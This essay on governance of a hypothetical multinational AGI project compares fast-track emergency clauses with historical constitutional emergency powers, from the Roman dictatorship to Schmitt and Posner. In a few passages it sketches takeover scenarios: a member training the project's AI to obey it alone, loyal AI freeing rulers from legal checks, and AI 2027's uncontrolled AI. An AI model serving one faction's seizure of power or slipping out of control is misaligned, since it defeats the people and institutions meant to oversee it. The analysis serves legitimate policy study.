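# Constitutional emergency powers as models for fast-track clauses in a joint AGI project

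## What a joint AGI project is and why it might need a way round vetoes

Many constitutions give a government powers in a crisis that it lacks in ordinary times, such as ruling by decree or detaining people without charge. Declaring a state of emergency unlocks these powers. Emergency powers are more than two thousand years old, and they have worked well in some places and gone badly wrong in others. That record is relevant to a proposal by some writers on AI policy that several governments build the most capable AI systems together, under rules that would let a few members block the rest. Such a project might one day have to act faster than its members can agree.

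Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all economically useful work that humans can do. A joint AGI project is one in which several governments together sponsor and oversee the building of AGI. The oversight matters as much as the money, because a project in which foreign governments only invest is a national project with foreign shareholders. No joint AGI project exists, and governments do not seem close to founding one. In September 2026 leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of advanced models and raised the possibility of a new international body to supervise them. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The following month the US and 16 other countries endorsed a declaration on "Super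 Intelligence", but IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) describes promises about scientific research, access to computing and training young scientists, with no commitment to build AI jointly.

A veto is the power of one member, or a minority of members, to block a decision. Some vetoes are explicit, like those of the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Others result from voting thresholds. At the International Monetary Fund, amendments need 85% of the votes, and the US alone holds enough to block one, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough literature review from a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Vetoes are common, according to the review, because states join readily and comply well when nobody can outvote them, though decisions come slowly.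 Majority rule is faster, but states that expect to be in the minority stay away. The strictest voting rules tend to cover money, security and changes to the founding treaty, and an AGI project would involve all three.

Large states have a further reason to hold out for a veto. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how countries might share control over rules built into AI chips. A major state that could not block a new rule alone would risk the others combining against it, for instance by slowing down a type of chip or model that it mainly uses. The paper therefore predicts that major states would bargain for a veto in practice. It adds that some might accept the risk, because letting a majority overrule any single state helps protect against that state growing too powerful.

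A fast-track clause lets a joint project act in a crisis without the consent its ordinary rules require. The danger is capture, in which the holder of a temporary power uses it to escape its limits permanently. For example, a member given sole control of the project for ninety days might use that time to make sure nobody can take control back.

Capture of an AGI project could be very hard to reverse. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that whoever governs the project decides what its systems will obey. If those systems then improve fast enough, the project could gain a lead that no outside power can check, and it would become in effect a world government. How likely this is depends on how fast AI progress is, how long it lasts and how few actors control it, and the note describes its conclusions as weakly held. The scenario AI 2027 has a small committee in charge of the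 leading project. It points out that, after a seizure of power, rulers with fully loyal AI systems would no longer need to heed the law, the public or their former allies. Those forces have usually restrained governments that overreached.

### The voting rules of "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes specific numbers for such a project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that the US and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications network. The plan is a sketch, and MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong. In the footnotes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he writes that he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all. But the plan is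 concrete enough to use in calculations, unlike most proposals of this kind.

The plan has nine founding members: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. A country's voting power depends on its equity. The US holds 52% and the other eight founders share 15%. Countries that agree not to train frontier models of their own share 10%, and later members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies may also buy equity but get no votes.

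Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US can take them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include the choice of company to develop the AI, limits on the principles its developers train it to follow, the deployment of a model, the release of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the standing of non-members, enforcement, and amendments to the treaty. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that this split gives allies real influence over a short list of decisions and leaves the rest to the US, which makes the plan easier for the US to accept and less likely to deadlock.

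A major decision needs the support of two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, so any four can block it, even with very little equity. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% equally, four of them would hold 7.5%. The US can block any decision alone, because all the other shareholders together have at most 48% of the votes, which is less than a simple majority.

Whether the US can also *pass* a major decision alone depends on who else is voting.

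| Who holds votes | Voting equity (points) | US share of votes | Does the US alone reach two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders, plus countries holding 11 points | 78 | 66.7% | Yes, exactly |
| Founders, plus countries that have bought all 23 points on sale | 90 | 57.8% | No, it needs 8 more points |
| Every share, including the 10% for countries in good standing | 100 | 52.0% | No, it needs nearly 15 more points |

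The top row describes the project at its founding, before anyone else has bought in. The US then has about 78% of the votes and passes the vote-share test without any allies. It may stay in that position for a long time. The plan lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, which suggests that the 10% for non-members carries no votes, and shares that companies buy are also left out of the count. If companies bought 12 of the 23 percentage points on sale, the US would hold two-thirds of the votes indefinitely. Apart from physical safeguards (kill switches in the data centres and model weights divided among the founders), only the founders' condition restrains the US, by requiring it to win the support of five of the other eight founders.

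The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix omits that condition and requires only two-thirds of vote share for major decisions. This may be a mistake, since the appendix is supposed to spell out the plan in the main text. But the treaty as drafted would let the US, at the outset, deploy a model, declare another country in breach or amend the treaty itself over the objections of all eight partners.

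Neither version contains an emergency clause. The original Intelsat had something nearer to one. Under its interim rules, described in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US began with 60.1% of the votes, and fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 points, which required at least some European support. For some of these decisions, such as those on budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. This happened automatically, without anyone having to declare a crisis. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so European members could delay a launch for two months but could not prevent it, though the US still needed support from other members. MacAskill borrowed Intelsat's weighted votes but not this rule.

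### A crisis that the ordinary rules could not meet

Suppose the members learn that a state outside the project is a few weeks away from a system that could design new weapons or take over AI research from humans. The plan's main way to pressure such a state is to cut it off from AI-related trade, which requires a ruling that the state is no longer in good standing. That ruling is a major decision, as are deploying a stronger model for defence and taking enforcement action against a member that has been helping the rival. Four founders with a lot of trade to lose could block all three, even in good faith, since they might doubt the intelligence or want another month to study it.

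A month could be a large part of the lead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best model with freely downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best proprietary ones. Intelsat's 60-day wait would take up nearly two-thirds of that lead. The figure is based on public models' benchmark scores, so a secret programme could be closer or further behind, and a project that pooled its members' resources might have a longer lead. But each day may now matter more. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

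The members should not necessarily want speed, however. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues both that developers must slow down and that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and a crisis of the kind just described would bring those aims into conflict. In AI 2027, China is a few months behind as superintelligence approaches, and the pressure leads the US to carry on despite signs that its AI is not under control. Allies with a veto might have stopped the US, but a fast-track clause would have removed that veto when it was most useful.

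The simplest fast-track clause for this project would drop the founders' condition during an emergency and keep the vote-share test. At the founding, that would suspend the allies' veto but not the American one, giving the US sole control of every major decision. A clause that also suspended the American veto would be more even-handed, but it is hard to see why the US would sign it. The case for a fast-track clause therefore depends not only on the harm delay could do, but also on who could act once the vetoes were suspended and whether the other members could get theirs back.

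### Six questions for every emergency power

States have faced versions of this problem many times and have used different mechanisms to handle it. Asking the same six questions about each case makes the cases easier to compare with each other and with a joint AGI project.

1. Who declares the emergency? The declarer decides that a crisis exists. In a companion note on a global convention to govern very rapid AI progress, Forethought gives this job to a panel of experts, who would use technical benchmarks as guidelines but make the final judgement themselves. The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI likewise lets an expert committee rule on whether AGI has arrived, though the ruling brings no new powers with it. It only starts a five-year limit on the interim arrangements.

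2. Who holds the power? The holder exercises the emergency powers once the declarer has acted. The two can be the same person or body, and then the holder chooses when to become powerful.

3. What does the power cover? Its mandate is the specific task for which the members grant it. "Keep this model's weights from being stolen" is a mandate that outsiders can check. "Protect the project" would justify almost anything.

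4. How does it end? A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. Other powers end with the task, or when the holder announces that the danger has passed, which may be never.

5. Who reviews it? A court may do so, or the members may vote on a measure after the holder has taken it, which is retrospective ratification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for holding AI development back, uses a version of the second method. A technical body can change certain rules quickly, but the changes lapse without the approval of an Executive Council on which the US and China, its initial members, each have a veto. The vetoes survive, and come after the action instead of before it.

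6. What happens if the holder refuses to stop? Answers to the other five are words in a treaty, and they work only while the holder obeys it or somebody else can compel obedience. A national government that overstays its emergency still depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers who may refuse to cooperate. Intelsat for AGI would put half of its computing power on US territory, and the systems running there might eventually do the work of all three.

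## Arguments for and against writing emergency powers into a constitution

Before the members of a joint AGI project argued about the terms of a fast-track clause, they would have to decide whether to have one. Political theorists have debated for about five hundred years whether states should write emergency powers into their constitutions. Some think that if a constitution has no emergency powers, leaders will break it in the first serious crisis. Others think that such powers invite abuse, or that written rules matter much less than who is strong enough to enforce them.

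### Machiavelli's dilemma

The classic case for emergency powers concerns the Roman dictator, a magistrate who could for a short time command alone and punish without appeal. Machiavelli, in *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of the *Discourses on Livy* that he wrote in the 1510s, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A republic acts slowly, because no council or magistrate can do much alone and it takes time to bring them to agree.
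2. Some dangers will not wait that long.
3. A republic that meets such a danger with no lawful way to act quickly must either obey its laws and perish, or break them and survive.
4. Breaking the laws for a good purpose makes it easier for someone to break them later for a bad one.
5. A republic should therefore create a lawful emergency office in advance.

The premises about slowness and urgency fit a joint AGI project well, since any four of the nine founders in "Intelsat for AGI" could hold up a major decision. The claim that a republic must otherwise choose between ruin and breaking its own laws is less secure, because it can also speed up its ordinary procedure, as the original Intelsat did with its 60-day rule. The legal scholar Oren Gross accepts that officials may have to break the law in a crisis, but would have them do so openly and ask for approval afterwards.

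Machiavelli was answering a writer who blamed the dictatorship for the tyranny that ended the Roman republic, because it gave Caesar a respectable title. Machiavelli replies that Caesar would have found another title, because "it is forces that easily acquire names, not names forces". He blames citizens who held their commands for too long. He thinks the properly appointed dictators did only good, because they served briefly and could act only against the danger that had prompted their appointment. They could not take authority from the Senate or the people, or remake the constitution. He also approves of having the consuls, Rome's two chief magistrates, appoint the man who would outrank them, because he thinks people resent a loss less when they inflict it on themselves. A joint project could copy this by letting the members who would lose their vetoes decide when that happens.

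The Decemvirate is an awkward case for Machiavelli, because the Romans freely elected these ten men to write laws and they became tyrants. He discusses it in his next chapter, *Why the creation of the Decemvirate in Rome*. A dictator governed alongside the consuls, the Senate and the tribunes (officials who protected ordinary citizens) and could not abolish any of them. The Ten replaced the consuls and tribunes, faced no appeal to the people and stayed in office into a second year. Machiavelli adds that an honest public does not protect against such power, because absolute power soon corrupts the public and wins its holder friends and partisans.

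Machiavelli's point about rival institutions is in tension with his previous chapter, which gives the virtue of the Roman people as one reason the dictators stayed harmless. But it is more useful for drafting, because a treaty can preserve a rival institution but cannot make anyone virtuous. Machiavelli also thought that a would-be tyrant needed great wealth and many followers, which no citizen of a law-abiding republic could have, but one member of a joint AGI project may have both from the start.

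Machiavelli's other model is Venice, which let a few citizens decide urgent matters without wider consultation, provided they all agreed. This was presumably the Council of Ten, according to an editorial note to the chapter. Venice created the council in 1310 to deal with a revolt and made it a regular body in 1355, so the emergency body Machiavelli praised had continued long after the emergency ended.

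### Rossiter's tests for a temporary dictatorship

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter turned this tradition into eleven tests in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He wrote after two world wars in which elected governments had made law by decree, postponed elections and tried civilians in special courts. By "constitutional dictatorship" he means a temporary concentration of power whose only purpose is to "end the crisis and restore normal times". He thinks history proves conclusively that democracies need it, but his evidence falls short of proof, since a democracy that used emergency powers and survived might also have survived without them. His tests are more useful than this thesis, and these are the ones on who declares an emergency, how long it lasts and what happens afterwards.

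| Matter | Rossiter's test | The difficulty he admits |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring the emergency | Those who will hold the power must not decide to start it | In practice the holders always seem to decide. Lincoln appointed himself and "had no alternative" |
| Ending it | Nor may they decide when it stops | Many US statutes leave this to the president |
| Duration | No emergency should begin without specific provision for its end, and none should outlast the crisis | Rome's rigid six-month limit does not quite suit the twentieth century |
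| Measures taken | They should have no permanent character or effect | Some crises demand a permanent measure, such as Lincoln's emancipation of slaves, which the people or the legislature should then approve |
| Return to normal | It should be as complete as possible | Each emergency leaves democracy a little more autocratic |

To illustrate the rule that whoever declares an emergency should not wield the powers, Rossiter cites the political scientist Carl Friedrich, who suggested that there might have been no crisis in 1933 if President Roosevelt had needed to appoint somebody else to wield them. But Rossiter recognizes that a legislature is unlikely to judge independently whether to declare an emergency when a disciplined party majority supports the executive. An expert panel would have the same weakness if the leading member of an AGI project chose most of the experts. Rossiter also recognizes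 that somebody outside the dictatorship must keep enough power to end it when its time limit expires, and he can think of nobody but the legislature.

Rossiter takes seriously the objection that a constitution can provide too much emergency power. Rulers who can invoke it easily will use it for every difficult problem, and unscrupulous ones can then do their harm legally. The encyclopedia entry *Crisis Government* makes the same point about emergency arrangements that stay in use for long periods. Rossiter's answer is careful drafting. He praises Britain's Emergency Powers Act of 1920, under which a declaration was valid for a month, and condemns the loose wording of the emergency article in Germany's Weimar constitution. Yet he recommends leaving the US president's inherent emergency power "intact and untrammeled", although this breaks his own rule against self-appointment, since the president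 both declares the emergency and holds the power. If Rossiter would waive the rule for his own government, other governments can hardly be expected to keep it under pressure.

U.S. history supports this. Levinson and Balkin, in *Constitutional Dictatorship*, an article that shares Rossiter's title, describe a pattern in which the president announces a crisis, Congress grants the new powers the president requests, and Congress then rarely repeals them, so they remain available for quite different purposes. Levinson and Balkin still think drafters can design the structure of emergency power in advance, even though they cannot foresee the emergencies.

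### Schmitt on the limits of rules

The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that emergency powers written into a constitution would fail in the crises that matter most. He developed this idea in the 1920s. After 1933 he sided with the Nazis and defended Hitler's killings of political opponents, so readers have good reason to ask what purpose his theory was meant to serve. Parts of it are still useful to anyone drafting an emergency clause.

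Carl Schmitt's *Dictatorship* (1921) distinguishes two kinds of emergency ruler. As Kalpokas (2014) summarizes it in *Book Review*, a commissarial dictator has a mandate to restore the existing order, while a sovereign dictator sets out to create a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* explains that they also draw their authority from different sources. The Roman dictator held a formal commission with a time limit. The governments of the French Revolution claimed to act for the French people, who then had no settled procedure for agreeing or objecting. In a joint AGI project, a member that used a fast-track clause to stop a theft of model weights would be a commissarial dictator. If it spent the emergency period training the project's systems to obey it alone, it would be creating a new order, even if it never changed the treaty.

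According to *From Constitutional Technique to Caesarist Ploy* (2013), Schmitt in 1921 separated dictatorship from Caesarism (roughly, one leader's personal rule with mass support), but in later Weimar writings he treated them as the same thing.

In *Political Theology* (1922), Carl Schmitt argues against setting rules for emergencies in advance. He writes that every legal rule presupposes a normal situation and that no rule applies to chaos. In his view, nobody can anticipate the details of an extreme emergency or what it will take to end one. He infers that the power to deal with it must be unlimited, and that a constitution can at most indicate who may act. For Schmitt, the real ruler, or sovereign, is "he who decides on the exception."

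The inference does not follow, because drafters who cannot list every power the holder might need can still name some that it will never need. They can forbid it to change the voting rules, or require it to stop after thirty days, without knowing anything about the crisis. Schmitt partly concedes this when he says that time limits, lists of permitted powers and mutual controls would make sovereignty less significant, though they would not abolish it. He could answer that in a truly extreme case the holder will have to ignore those limits too. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how people behave, and the record of actual emergencies can be evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that in many Western democracies nobody could successfully suspend the whole law, and that it would be implausible to say those countries have no legal order.

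Schmitt's argument about definitions is stronger. A phrase like "grave threat to the project" leaves the decision to whoever interprets it. Where people disagree about what is normal, the interpreter also has to take a side. A rival's rapid progress might look like an emergency in Washington and like ordinary competition in The Hague. Members would therefore do better to focus their bargaining on who declares an emergency than on how to define one.

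### Posner and Vermeule on politics as the real restraint

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, share Schmitt's low opinion of legal limits but worry much less about the consequences. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011) they argue that courts and Congress do little to restrain a modern president, in an emergency or outside one. They think most of the restraint comes from voters and public opinion, because a president who abuses power loses support and then elections. These forces, they write, "at least block the most lurid forms of executive abuse" (quoted in Law & Liberty's review). They also point out that no democracy with a sufficiently high average income has collapsed (reported in The American Conservative). They conclude that fear of dictatorship, which they call "tyrannophobia", does harm by denying presidents powers they could use well.

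Vermeule introduces the book with a passage from the historian Macaulay, who says the law hardly restrained England's Tudor monarchs, but they knew that if they went too far the nation would rise and defeat them. Macaulay contrasts them with the Caesars, who kept the outward forms of a republic but ruled through a great standing army.

A member with sole control of very capable AI would resemble the Caesars more than the Tudors, because it would depend less on people who could refuse to cooperate. Elections are also a weaker check between countries than within one, since Dutch or Japanese voters cannot remove an American president, and American voters have little reason to defend a Dutch or Japanese veto. The Mises Institute's review adds that a leader may sincerely serve the public but be badly mistaken about what is good for it. Voters looking for insincerity would not catch such a leader,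 who in an AGI project might be someone convinced that safety tests would make the project lose the race.

Law and politics are also harder to separate than Posner and Vermeule suggest, because written rules partly determine who will be strong enough to resist. *Resisting Democratic Backsliding* argues this against scholars who concluded from Weimar that constitutions can do little to prevent democratic breakdown. It draws on secret reports by German émigrés of the 1940s, who wanted a framework in which parties representing the main social and economic divisions would compete within agreed bounds. Dividing the model weights among the founders, as *Intelsat for AGI* proposes, would serve a similar purpose by physical means, because members would still have something to bargain with after a treaty had failed.

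### Whether emergency powers ratchet upward

Civil libertarians also worry that each emergency increases the executive's power and that some of the increase remains afterwards, a claim known as the ratchet hypothesis. Rossiter held a strong version of it, writing that every constitutional government that had used emergency powers was permanently altered, always towards a more powerful state.

Posner and Vermeule, in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), object that nobody has identified a mechanism that would let power rise but keep it from falling. They think the hypothesis implausibly assumes that the people who consent to the changes are poor at anticipating where those changes lead. They attribute the growth in executive power to long-term changes in technology and population, and add that individual rights may have grown too.

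A ratchet could plausibly arise when the holder of an emergency power can block its removal. In the American pattern that Levinson and Balkin describe, taking a power back requires a new law, which the president who holds the power can veto. The US would have the same advantage under Intelsat for AGI if ending an emergency required a vote, because it could block any vote. A ratchet is therefore most likely where a power continues by default and its holder has a say in ending it. A sunset clause removes that advantage by making the power expire by default. This does not show that ratchets are common.

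Evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic is suggestive at best. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste* uses data from each US state and finds that regulatory restrictions related to the pandemic grew by 0.41% between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72% between 2020 and 2021. The study presents this growth as a ratchet, but the pandemic was still going on in 2021, so these figures can't show whether the restrictions remained after the crisis, as a ratchet would require.

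Vermeule (2008) argues that growth in executive authority is the wrong thing to measure. Executives usually gain authority in emergencies, and should gain some, so he asks whether legislators give them more than rational legislators would. This is fair, but there is no agreed way to calculate the right amount, so excess is almost as hard to rule out as to prove.

### The case against any exception

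Posner and Vermeule's main opponents hold that the same constitutional rules should apply in a crisis as at any other time, which the two call the strict enforcement view. The same rules can still produce different results, because American courts already weigh a right against the strength of the government's interest. A search that would be unlawful in a drugs case might be lawful if it could prevent a terrorist attack. Supporters add that frightened people back unwise policies, so rules that slow them down are most valuable in an emergency. In an AGI project, vetoes could slow down members tempted to skip safety work in a panic. But the flexibility of the courts does not carry over so well, because a judge who weighs a new danger can rule at once, whereas four founders who weigh it may still refuse to consent.

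US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson shared Machiavelli's worry about precedent but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen who had stayed at home after the army ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave the area. Jackson dissented. He reasoned that even an unconstitutional military order is unlikely to outlast the emergency, and a later commander can revoke it. But a court that finds the order constitutional creates a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any authority with a plausible claim of urgent need. He also argued that judges have no real means of checking the army's claims of necessity. He concluded that courts should neither enforce such orders nor stop the army from carrying them out.

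Machiavelli thought the illegal act set the dangerous precedent, while Jackson thought the legal approval of it did. The approval in *Korematsu* may have done less damage than Jackson feared, since no US government relied on it to intern a racial group before the Supreme Court disowned the decision in 2018. His argument also applies most strongly to courts that stretch ordinary law to cover a crisis. A separate emergency clause could partly answer it, because measures taken under the clause need not set a precedent for normal times. Jackson came close to accepting this in a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. He wrote that the framers of the US Constitution suspected emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". But he also concluded from foreign experience that such powers are compatible with free government if someone other than the executive using them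 controls them, which is nearly Rossiter's rule.

Posner and Vermeule, in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, agree with Jackson that courts are badly placed to correct a government in a crisis. But they deny that democracy is any more likely to fail in a crisis than in normal times, so they want judges to defer, whereas Jackson wanted judges to withhold their approval. They and Jackson disagree about whether a court's approval has lasting effects of its own.

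The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus rejects the exception more thoroughly. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argues that law includes principles such as fairness and the duty to give reasons, and that a government acting outside them has no legal authority. He warns of "black holes", where no law constrains officials, and "grey holes", where legal constraints exist but are too weak to stop officials doing as they please. He considers grey holes worse because they make lawless action look lawful. He proposes creating institutions suited to emergencies, such as tribunals that can examine secret evidence, so that officials can act quickly and still have to answer for what they do.

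Vermeule replied in a 2009 article that some holes are unavoidable, because legislators cannot foresee every emergency and judges will not press the executive hard during one. A joint AGI project would also start without the courts and legal habits on which Dyzenhaus relies. But his warning is still practical. A review panel that could not inspect the project's data centres or question its engineers would be a grey hole, and the other members might be safer knowing that they had no review at all.

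### Predictions that evidence could test

Some of these disagreements are about facts. The arguments of Machiavelli, Rossiter and Dyzenhaus depend on written limits changing what holders of emergency power do. Posner and Vermeule's view implies that countries with strict emergency clauses will behave much like countries with loose ones, once differences in wealth and political competition are taken into account. Schmitt's view implies that limits will hold in moderate crises and fail in extreme ones. Comparisons between countries can mislead, because the countries where politics already restrains leaders may be the ones that write strict clauses. A government that behaved differently after its own rules changed would be better evidence that the rules matter.

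Whether powers outlast crises is easier to observe, though it takes a long time. If the ratchet hypothesis is right, executive power should jump in each emergency and stay near its new level for years afterwards. If technology and population are causing the growth in executive power, it should rise in quiet decades as well. If powers survive mainly because ending them takes a vote, writing in automatic expiry should help, and so should Bruce Ackerman's proposal that each renewal need a larger majority than the last. Neither will help much against a holder of emergency powers who ignores written limits.

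Machiavelli predicted that governments with no emergency clause will break the law in a crisis. Jackson's remark about kindling suggests that governments with a clause will declare more emergencies. Both could be right, in which case drafters must choose between occasional illegal emergencies and frequent legal ones. Illegal emergencies are hard to count because governments rarely admit to breaking the law. Posner notes in his review of Ackerman's *The Decline and Fall of the American Republic* that the lawyers who defended President George W. Bush's counter-terrorism policies believed the Constitution let him ignore statutes inconsistent with national security. On their reading, he broke no law, and the Constitution already contained a broad, unwritten emergency power. The leading member of a joint AGI project could likewise claim in a crisis that the project's treaty had always let it override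 a veto in self-defence.

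## The Roman dictatorship

Machiavelli and Rossiter took much of their case for written emergency powers from Rome, although the Romans never wrote their constitution down. Officials followed custom, and historians have to infer the rules of the dictatorship from what dictators did. For most of the Republic (509 to 27 BC), the two consuls served for a year at a time, and each could veto the other. Van den Berge explains in *Roman Dictatorship* that the aim was to prevent another king. The arrangement could also end in deadlock, so the Romans sometimes put one man above both consuls. In *Dictator* (2021), the historian Mark Wilson counts at least 85 dictatorships over three centuries, for purposes that ranged from repelling invaders to placating the gods.

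### From the call to the resignation

A dictatorship usually began with advice from the Senate, a council of former officials that could not give the consuls orders. The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, knows of only one time the consuls refused this advice, in 431 BC, and the tribunes made them comply. If both consuls were in Rome and could not agree on a dictator, they drew lots to decide which of them would choose.

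That consul then named the dictator alone, at night. He could pick anyone except himself, so a consul who wanted the job needed his colleague's help. In 310 BC the Senate wanted the general Papirius Cursor, whom the consul Fabius hated. Livy's history of Rome, *Ab urbe condita*, describes Fabius staring at the ground while the Senate's envoys pleaded with him. He named Papirius at midnight, then sent the envoys away without a word. In 249 BC the Senate told the consul Claudius Pulcher to name a dictator because he had bungled his own command, and he chose his freedman (a former slave). The appointment was valid, but the freedman soon had to resign.

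The new dictator might then ask an assembly to confirm his power. Devereaux knows of no assembly that refused, and thinks the vote may have been optional. But it could cause delay, and Livy reports that Papirius had to adjourn the vote because the ward due to vote first had also voted first in the years of two famous disasters.

Each dictator had a mandate, most commonly "for the business to be done", which in practice meant a war. Other dictators held elections while the consuls were away, put down unrest or performed a religious rite. In 216 BC, after many senators died in Hannibal's victory at Cannae, Fabius Buteo became dictator to fill the empty seats. Plutarch writes in *Life of Fabius Maximus* that Buteo chose the new senators, then immediately dismissed his attendants and went to do private business in the forum.

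Within his mandate, a dictator outranked everyone, including the consuls, who stayed in office. He chose a deputy, the master of the horse. He could not make laws by decree, but he could propose them to an assembly. His authority was weaker outside his mandate. For example, Manius Valerius became dictator in 494 BC during a war and a revolt by the plebeians (the citizens outside Rome's hereditary nobility, the patricians). He defeated the foreign enemy and urged the Senate to compromise with the plebeians. When the Senate refused, he told it that his powers could not settle the quarrel, and resigned.

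Most dictators resigned as soon as they had finished their task. Cincinnatus, the most famous, did so after 15 days in 458 BC and after 21 days in 439 BC. Devereaux thinks that only his speed was unusual. A dictator had little to gain from a few more weeks in office, and a quick success followed by a showy resignation made his reputation.

### Which vetoes a dictator escaped

The consuls could veto each other, but a dictator had no equal colleague who could veto him. It is much less clear whether the tribunes could.

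The Greek historian Polybius wrote that every office except the tribunate lapses when the Romans appoint a dictator (quoted in Easton, *A New Perspective on the Early Roman Dictatorship, 501-300 B.C.*, 2010). Plutarch also wrote that only the tribunes kept their power. Both were wrong about the other offices, since the consuls plainly stayed in office, so their claims about the tribunes are less reliable. Livy, by contrast, wrote that in all the struggles between tribunes and consuls the dictator's powers had "always been above controversy". Modern historians also disagree. Van den Berge writes that no other office could check a dictator, while Devereaux writes that the tribunes were outside his control.

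Livy's stories do not fit his own rule very well. In his account, two tribunes pressed on in 368 BC with popular bills that their fellow tribunes had vetoed, and the patricians responded by having Camillus made dictator, using an emergency power to enforce a veto. Camillus resigned before the contest was over. Some of Livy's sources blamed a flaw in his nomination. Others said the tribunes had persuaded the plebeians to threaten him with a fine of 500,000 asses (bronze coins). Livy prefers the first explanation, partly because he assumes that a dictator could have blocked the fine, which is the point in dispute.

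The case of Papirius doesn't settle the question either. In 325 BC, during an earlier dictatorship, he wanted to execute his master of the horse for fighting a battle against orders. This was the same Fabius who had to name him dictator fifteen years later. According to Livy, Fabius's father appealed to the people and reminded Papirius that even a Roman king had once submitted to such an appeal. Papirius went to the assembly to argue his case, and warned the tribunes that they would be to blame if military discipline collapsed. He gave way only when the people and the tribunes begged him to, so nobody found out whether they could have compelled him.

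The clearest evidence that the tribunes' veto could hold against a dictator comes from 353 BC. A recent law had opened one of the two consulships to plebeians, but the dictator Titus Manlius wanted two patricians elected. The tribunes vetoed the election. Manlius left office without holding it, and the Senate eventually gave in. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic*, part of a website that collects ancient texts and modern scholarship on them, recounts the dispute from Livy.

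The tribunes could therefore probably obstruct a dictator in domestic politics, though perhaps not in his command of an army. A fast-track clause could similarly suspend vetoes over the response to a crisis, such as shutting down a stolen model, but keep them for anything that changes who governs the project.

Checks that survive into a crisis can also do harm. In 217 BC many Romans, impatient with the dictator Fabius Maximus for avoiding battle with Hannibal, passed a law giving his deputy Minucius equal power. Minucius soon got into trouble and Fabius had to rescue him. Rome then abandoned Fabius's strategy and lost at Cannae the following year.

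### The supposed six-month limit

Many accounts, including Rossiter's and Devereaux's, say that a dictator could serve for at most six months. Much of this claim's authority comes from the nineteenth-century German historian Theodor Mommsen, who wanted to present Roman public law as a complete system and wrote of an "absolute time limit".

The record contradicts Mommsen on the six-month limit. In *The Dictator's Trust* (2012), the Dutch legal historian Marc de Wilde found that six of 94 recorded dictators seem to have stayed well beyond six months. Van den Berge notes that no surviving source reports any controversy about it. Wilson also rejects the limit. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review's review of *Dictator* (2022), he thinks the first dictators may have had such a rule, but that it probably fell out of use once they had set the example of resigning when the task was done.

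Wilson adds that Sulla, who held the office for more than six months in the first century BC, would not have broken a real limit, because doing so would have risked invalidating everything he did. This argument is weak because Sulla held office under a special law that set no time limit and could have overridden an older limit. De Wilde's six cases are better evidence.

If de Wilde and Wilson are right, we can learn little about sunset clauses from Rome. The Romans expected a dictator's power to end with his task, which works only if other people can see that the task is finished. That is easy to see when the task is to hold an election, but people could argue for years about whether a joint AGI project was safe from its rivals.

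### The one dictator who overstayed

In the 66 cases cited in the review of Wilson's book, Lucius Manlius Imperiosus was the only dictator who tried to stay beyond his mandate, in 363 BC. Rome was suffering from an epidemic, and the Tiber had flooded the Circus. Some old men remembered that a dictator had once ended an epidemic by hammering a ritual nail into a temple wall, so the Senate had a dictator appointed to do it again.

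Manlius instead behaved as if he had a military mandate. He wanted a war with the Hernici, a neighbouring people, and conscripted men for it so harshly that all the tribunes opposed him. He gave way and resigned. Key to Umbria's *Dictatorship Clavi Figendi Causa* collects the evidence for what followed. In Livy's account, a tribune prosecuted Manlius the next year for his brutality, while Cicero records a charge of extending his dictatorship by a few days. Wilson notes that hammering in a nail took a day or two at most, so any charge of overstaying must have meant staying after the job was done. But the classicist Stephen Oakley doubts that the prosecution happened, since so much detail could hardly have survived from 362 BC to Livy's time.

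The dictatorship's good record of one failure in 66 counts only dictators who went beyond their mandates, and a dictator could serve a faction without doing that. From 353 to 350 BC, patricians repeatedly used dictators to try to keep plebeians out of the consulship. Key to Umbria quotes Livy on the dictator of 351 BC, who took office to stop the electorate from applying the new law and failed. His successor, Lucius Furius Camillus, held an election in which he and another patrician won the two consulships. Because his mandate was to hold an election, this does not count as a violation. In a joint AGI project, a member with a mandate to secure the data centres could likewise stay within it while choosing guards and engineers loyal to itself.

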